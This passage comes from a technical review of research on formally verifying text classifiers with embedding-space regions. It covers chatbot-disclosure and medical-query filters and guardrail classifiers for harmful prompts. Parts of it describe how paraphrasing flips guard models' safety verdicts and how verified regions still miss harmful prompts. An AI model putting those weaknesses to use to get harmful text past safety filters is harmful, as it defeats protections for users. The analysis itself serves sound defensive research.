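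Regions that are far too large mostly can't be proved, even after training. After adversarial training, ERAN proved none of the large shrunken boxes and at most 6% of the boxes around clusters.

### How new the new sentences are

Casadio and colleagues describe generalisability as "a heuristic for the number of semantically-similar unseen sentences" in a set of regions. They find it encouraging that the word-level boxes contain 47.67% of the new RUAR sentences while filling only about 6 × 10^−23 of the volume of the smallest box around the whole dataset.

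The contrast is less surprising than it looks. The box around the dataset is about 0.72 wide in a typical dimension and a word-level box about 0.1, or roughly a seventh as wide. Over 30 dimensions, that makes the word-level box's volume about (1/7)^30 of the larger box's, a tiny fraction. Each new sentence is also a slightly altered version of a sentence that already has a box around it, so it ought to land nearby rather than at a random point in the space.

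Six of the 11 kinds of alteration in the RUAR test set are also the six word-level rules that produced the word-level boxes. Some of the "new" sentences may therefore be identical to ones used to draw the boxes, since a short sentence like "Are you a robot?" has only four words to delete and one verb to negate. Any repeats the researchers didn't remove are inside a box by construction.

This overlap could explain why semantic boxes contain more new sentences than cubes on RUAR but have almost no such advantage on Medical. Only one of the 12 kinds of alteration listed for the Medical test set is a Polyjuice rephrasing, so most of its sentences are altered in ways that were not used to build the boxes. The datasets also differ in other ways, and the paper does not break the results down by kind of alteration. Such a breakdown would show whether a box drawn from word changes also contains sentences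 with typos.

A second problem is that the 47.67% includes sentences in unproved boxes. For the baseline network, Marabou proved only 11.69% of the boxes. If the sentences inside the boxes were spread evenly among them, and no boxes overlapped, the proved boxes would contain about 5.6% of all the new sentences. With the best training, the same estimate is about 21.5%. The true figures could be lower, because the boxes that are easiest to prove may also be the smallest. Generalisability is the same before and after training, although the number of proved boxes nearly quadruples, so it doesn't measure the share of new sentences that have a guarantee. The researchers' later experiments count only sentences in proved boxes.

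Neither figure estimates how many real users' questions would fall in a proved region. Users who want to know whether they are talking to a human will write their own questions rather than misspell sentences from RUAR. A better test would use questions that weren't used to draw the regions. The researchers had such questions in the test sets they used to measure accuracy, but their generalisability tables don't include them.

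Kezins and colleagues, including Luca Arnaboldi, who also worked on both LAIV papers, ran a test of this kind on guardrail classifiers, which detect harmful prompts. They adapted ANTONIO's rotated boxes to three classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew the boxes around each classifier's own representations of prompts, taken just before its final layer, instead of using a separate sentence embedder. They built the boxes from 9,900 toxic prompts and checked how many of another 100 fell inside.

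A single box, built the same way for each model, captured 83% of the unseen prompts for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. With 100 test prompts, each figure could be off by seven or eight points, but the difference between the models is far larger. Dividing the prompts into clusters reduced the GPT-2 figure to about 61% and raised the Llama figure to at most 28%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with LAIV's, because the boxes here enclose thousands of different prompts, while LAIV's enclose variants of one sentence.

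Kezins and colleagues could not fully prove any of these sets of boxes, whether the set held one box or many. For all three classifiers, every set included points that the classifier labels harmless. A weak verifier can't explain the failures, because the part of the classifier under test is a single linear layer followed by a function that preserves the order of the scores, so the formula for the lowest score settles each case exactly.

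## Whether a verified region contains only sentences with the right meaning

A proof about a box shows that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere inside it. Whether that answer is right for every sentence in the box depends on two assumptions, which Casadio and colleagues think most papers on text verification take for granted. The first is that the embedding puts sentences with similar meanings close together and those with different meanings far apart. The second is that a typo, a changed word or a rephrasing doesn't change the sentence's class.

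Vicuna's rephrasing "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" breaks the second assumption, because it is no longer a question about whether the other party is human. The box contains this sentence by construction, so a proof that the whole box is positive guarantees that the sentence is misclassified. The mistake is in the specification, the statement that the verifier had to prove, rather than in the proof.

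The first assumption can fail even if every variant is good, because the box may still contain an unrelated sentence that wasn't used to draw it.

### How often a variant changes class

To see how often the second assumption fails, Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to judge whether the positive label was still correct for each of 290 pairs of original and altered sentences, 160 from RUAR and 130 from Medical. The sample had ten pairs for each kind of typo and word change, plus 50 Vicuna rephrasings per dataset.

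| Variants | Annotator 1: yes / no / unsure | Annotator 2: yes / no / unsure |
|---|---|---|
| RUAR, typos and word changes | 88% / 1% / 11% | 85% / 5% / 10% |
| RUAR, rephrasings | 78% / 20% / 2% | 70% / 24% / 6% |
| Medical, typos and word changes | 90% / 0% / 10% | 97.5% / 0% / 2.5% |
| Medical, rephrasings | 88% / 4% / 8% | 74% / 0% / 26% |

With 50 RUAR rephrasings in the sample, the true share of wrong labels could be about 10% to 35%. Even 10% would matter, because Vicuna produced roughly four rephrasings per sentence, and a single wrong one puts a sentence with the wrong meaning inside the box. If each rephrasing had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 59% of the boxes would contain at least one wrong sentence (1 − 0.8^4). The errors probably cluster around awkward sentences, which would bring the share of affected boxes closer to 20%.

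The annotators rarely rejected a Medical label, most likely because the class is defined by topic, and a clumsy rephrasing of a question about headaches is still about headaches. But a RUAR sentence changes class once it is no longer a question about the chatbot itself. In one pair, "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" became "does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the sentences as similar in meaning but the label as wrong.

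Some rephrasings keep the right label but are useless. For example, Vicuna turned "Hair loss!" into "Thou art bereft of thy tresses!", which is still a medical complaint but not one that a patient would type. Such a variant can enlarge the box and make it harder to verify without covering any likely question.

The annotators also disagreed about which labels were wrong. Their intraclass correlation was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and around 0 is none. This statistic suits the data badly, partly because it tends to be low when most answers are the same. The annotation form also coded "yes" as 1, "no" as 2 and "unsure" as 3, so if the researchers used those codes directly, "yes" against "unsure" counted as a bigger disagreement than "yes" against "no". Still, the researchers describe the RUAR label as ambiguous, and more annotators would help.

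### Filtering by cosine similarity

Nobody can check tens of thousands of variants by hand, so Casadio and colleagues tried an automatic filter. It computes the cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v, which depends only on the angle between them:

$\cos(u, v) = \dfrac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$

The value is 1 if both point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter keeps a variant only if its similarity to the original is above 0.6. For the positive RUAR sentences, it removed 33% of the rephrasings, 12% of the typos and less than 1% of the word changes. The researchers then redrew the boxes and retrained the classifier on them.

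Marabou proved 21.89% of the filtered RUAR boxes, up from 15.92% without the filter, and generalisability rose from 19.00% to 21.65%. On Medical, verifiability rose from 70.61% to 73.47% and generalisability from 70.05% to 70.60%.

The higher verifiability is weak evidence that the filter removed sentences with the wrong meaning. Removing the variants furthest from the original reduces the volume of the boxes by several orders of magnitude, and smaller boxes are easier to verify whatever the removed sentences meant.

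The rise in generalisability surprised the researchers, since smaller boxes should contain fewer sentences. They conjecture that the boxes' better fit outweighs the lost volume. Another explanation is that the test may have reused the sentences that produced the boxes. The test sets contain 44,013 RUAR sentences and 15,530 Medical ones, exactly as many as the variants that went into the filter. Vicuna returned an irregular number of rephrasings, so a fresh set would be unlikely to have the same size. The "new" sentences therefore appear to be the original variants. If so, each lies in its own box unless the filter removed it, and proving more boxes automatically raises generalisability. This would also explain why the two measures are so close on Medical.

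A more basic problem is that the filter relies on the embedding it is supposed to check. If the embedding wrongly places a sentence near the original, the sentence passes. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), which uses a different embedding model, SONAR, changing "may" to "may very well" in a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most of the general-purpose embeddings likewise failed to rate a paraphrase of a headline clearly above the headline's negation.

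Negation matters less for LAIV's two classes than for many others, because "Are you not a chatbot?" is still a question about chatbots. But the weakness extends beyond negation. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026), cosine similarity was around 0.68 to 0.71 whether or not a statement belonged to the sentence it was compared with, so a threshold of 0.6 would typically accept both kinds. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did much better, and might make a better filter for ANTONIO.

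### Larger embedding models

*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that some embedding models could not distinguish edits that keep a sentence's meaning from edits that change it, while others could. Casadio and colleagues compared Sentence-BERT (S-BERT), which has 22 million parameters, with two S-GPT models, which have 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion.

Marabou verified a smaller share of regions for the larger models. After robust training, it verified 11.27% of the RUAR boxes for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 11.63% for the 2.7-billion-parameter one, about half the best S-BERT result. On Medical, it verified 20.19% and 24.92%, compared with 73.47% for the best S-BERT result.

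The researchers connect this with volume, since the S-GPT boxes are 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger. In 30 dimensions, that makes them about 54 to 68 times as wide. But the difference may be partly due to the scale of each model's vectors. If one model's vectors are all 60 times as long as another's, its boxes are also 60 times as wide, and a classifier can compensate with smaller weights. Dividing each box's width by the spread of the whole dataset would give a fairer comparison.

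The S-GPT classifiers also raise more false alarms. Recall is the share of positive sentences that a classifier finds. A footnote in the paper swaps the definitions of recall and precision, but the results follow the standard ones. With the largest S-GPT model and unfiltered training, recall on RUAR was 99.80% and precision was 60.18%. On a balanced test set, a classifier that always answered "positive" would have 100% recall and 50% precision.

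### Embedding error

To measure failures of both assumptions at once, Casadio and colleagues introduced embedding error. Let V be a set of embedded sentences from the wrong class and $S_1, \dots, S_l$ the regions. Then

$F = \dfrac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathbb{I}[V \cap S_i \neq \emptyset]$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the region contains at least one sentence from V and 0 otherwise. For V, the researchers altered negative sentences with the same typos, word changes and rephrasings that they used for the positive ones. These are the RUAR results:

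| Embedding and training | Regions proved | Regions with an error | Negative sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-BERT, baseline | 2.56% | 1 of 3,400 | 27 of 40,270 |
| S-BERT, trained without filter | 15.92% | 1 of 3,400 | 72 of 40,270 |
| S-BERT, trained with filter | 21.89% | 3 of 3,400 | 101 of 40,270 |
| S-GPT 1.3 billion, trained | 11.27% | 2 of 3,400 | 27 of 40,270 |
| S-GPT 2.7 billion, trained | 11.63% | 1 of 3,400 | 18 of 40,270 |

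The highest embedding error was therefore 0.09%, and the error on Medical was zero in every experiment. The researchers conclude that the effects "do not seem to be severe in practice" but may vary between applications.

The percentage is lower than it should be, because the researchers seem to count errors only in proved regions and then divide by all regions. The formula doesn't involve a network, so the count should be the same for every network tested on the same regions. But according to the table's caption in the journal version, Casadio and colleagues tested the S-BERT baseline and the filtered network on the same regions and found one error for the baseline and three for the filtered network, presumably because more regions were proved for the filtered network. Dividing by proved regions instead gives 1.1% for the baseline (one error in about 87 regions) and 0.4% for the filtered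 network (three in about 744). These figures are still small, and with so few errors they are very uncertain.

The number of regions with errors does not show how many sentences are affected. Without the filter, a single region contained 72 altered negative sentences. With the filter, more regions were proved, and the number with errors rose from one to three.

A low error rate in proved regions is partly a result of verification itself. If a box contains a negative sentence that the classifier labels correctly, the box can't be proved positive, so it isn't counted. The only errors left are negative sentences that the classifier labels positive. This screening is useful to an operator, but it makes embedding error a poor measure of how well the boxes matched meaning before verification.

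The definition has a larger gap, because V contains only variants of negative sentences. If rephrasing a positive sentence makes it negative, the result is not counted, even though it was used to draw the box. The Vicuna example shows this kind of failure, and the annotators found it in at least a fifth of the RUAR rephrasings they judged. Some of those boxes will have failed verification, and the filter may have removed some of the bad rephrasings, but the researchers did not have people check the remaining sentences. The true error among proved RUAR regions could therefore be far above 0.4%.

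The negative test sentences also have problems. On RUAR, only about 12.5% of the word-level variants of negative sentences passed the similarity threshold with all three embedding models, compared with about 99% for positive sentences. The same rules should not produce such a large gap, so this looks like a data error. If the variants are faulty, 43% of the RUAR test set is unreliable, but if the researchers only compared them with the wrong originals, the embedding error is unaffected. On Medical, only 1,137 of the 12,709 negative variants were rephrasings, which makes the zero result less reassuring.

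The errors the researchers found include "You a chump" and "You a liar", which were in proved regions, possibly the same one. Both are variants of negative questions with the same form as "Are you a robot?". The pair about a computer with feelings is also among the errors, this time listed as a negative sentence and its variant. The original does ask whether "you" are human, so this may be a labelling mistake in RUAR.

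Embedding errors are much more common in boxes that enclose many different sentences. Kezins and colleagues tested 100 harmless prompts against boxes built around harmful ones, and they report a precision of 56% for GPT-2's single box. They define precision as the share of harmless prompts outside the box, which would put 44 of the 100 inside. Under the standard definition, about 65 would be inside. LAIV's small boxes avoid most of these errors, but they cover only close variants of known sentences.

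### A filter in front of a chatbot

Casadio and colleagues propose placing the verified classifier in front of a language model. If the classifier labels a query positive, the system sends it to a tightly controlled rule-based program. Otherwise, the language model answers.

For this use, false positives are much less harmful than false negatives, because an unnecessary refusal is annoying but unsafe medical advice may injure someone. The researchers therefore verify only positive regions. If they instead verified regions of supposedly harmless queries, an embedding error could place a dangerous query in one of those regions, and it would be let through as verified safe.

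False alarms could still make a chatbot hard to use. On a balanced test set, the S-BERT classifier trained on the filtered RUAR boxes would wrongly flag about 17% of the negative sentences, compared with 4% for the baseline. At that rate, a chatbot would answer about one in six unrelated questions by saying that it is a machine. The rate could be lower in practice, because ordinary conversation may contain fewer near misses than RUAR.

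If a query's embedding falls inside a proved region, the classifier is certain to label it positive, and the controlled program will handle it. The proof doesn't establish that the query belongs to the positive class, or that the unverified embedding model will place a similar query in the same region. Outside the proved regions, the classifier's answer is usually correct but not guaranteed. The unproved space includes the 78% of RUAR boxes that Marabou did not prove and all the space between boxes.

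The researchers suggest using the proved regions together with the classifier, so that the classifier can catch positive queries outside them. But the regions add nothing to detection, because the classifier already labels every point in them positive. An operator could gain more by flagging every query that falls in a box, proved or not. This takes at most 60 comparisons per box and guarantees a positive answer everywhere in all 3,400 boxes without a verifier. It would also cause more false alarms, including any that result from bad rephrasings.

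To justify training a dedicated classifier, Casadio and colleagues tested Vicuna itself as a filter, using only a prompt. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 55% on RUAR and 64% on Medical. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The model dates from 2023, and API errors left about 40% of its answers missing. The scoring also looked for a prescribed reply, so it partly measured how well Vicuna followed a format.

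More recent guard models, which are language models trained to detect unsafe text, can still change their verdicts when a text is rephrased. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open models on chatbot responses. At least one paraphrase changed the verdict for 36% to 75% of the responses that a model had confidently rated unsafe, but for less than 1% of those it had confidently rated safe. Several of the figures for unsafe responses are round numbers, such as 50% and 75%, which suggests small samples. The study also depends on the second assumption, since the same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning.

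Training on paraphrases reduced the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%, and accuracy rose for five of the six models. The improvement carried over less well to unfamiliar styles such as legalese and pirate talk. For Granite Guardian, the rate of changed verdicts among confidently safe responses rose from 18.90% to 26.85%. Unlike LAIV's method, this training gives no guarantee, but it changes the whole guard model instead of a small classifier behind a fixed embedding.

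Formal work on guardrails has so far been better at finding failures than at ruling them out. Kezins and colleagues can't turn the counterexamples from their boxes back into text, so a counterexample alone doesn't show that any real prompt would get through. They also ran the classifiers on the harmful prompts used to draw the boxes. Some scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds for classifying a prompt as harmful, so the boxes contained harmful prompts that the classifiers missed as well as empty space.

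They also tried a probabilistic guarantee. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful prompts' representations and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier would label harmful. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, that share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. Each figure is a guarantee about real prompts only to the extent that the fitted distribution resembles them.

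### What papers should report

Casadio and colleagues ask researchers in text verification to report more than the percentage of regions proved. Under their proposal, every paper would state whether its regions are geometric or semantic and, if semantic, which alterations produced them. It would also give the volume, generalisability and embedding error of the verified regions, and show how precision and recall vary with the choice of embedding model. For embedding error to be comparable between papers, researchers would also need to report the number of proved regions and have people check a sample of the variants inside them.
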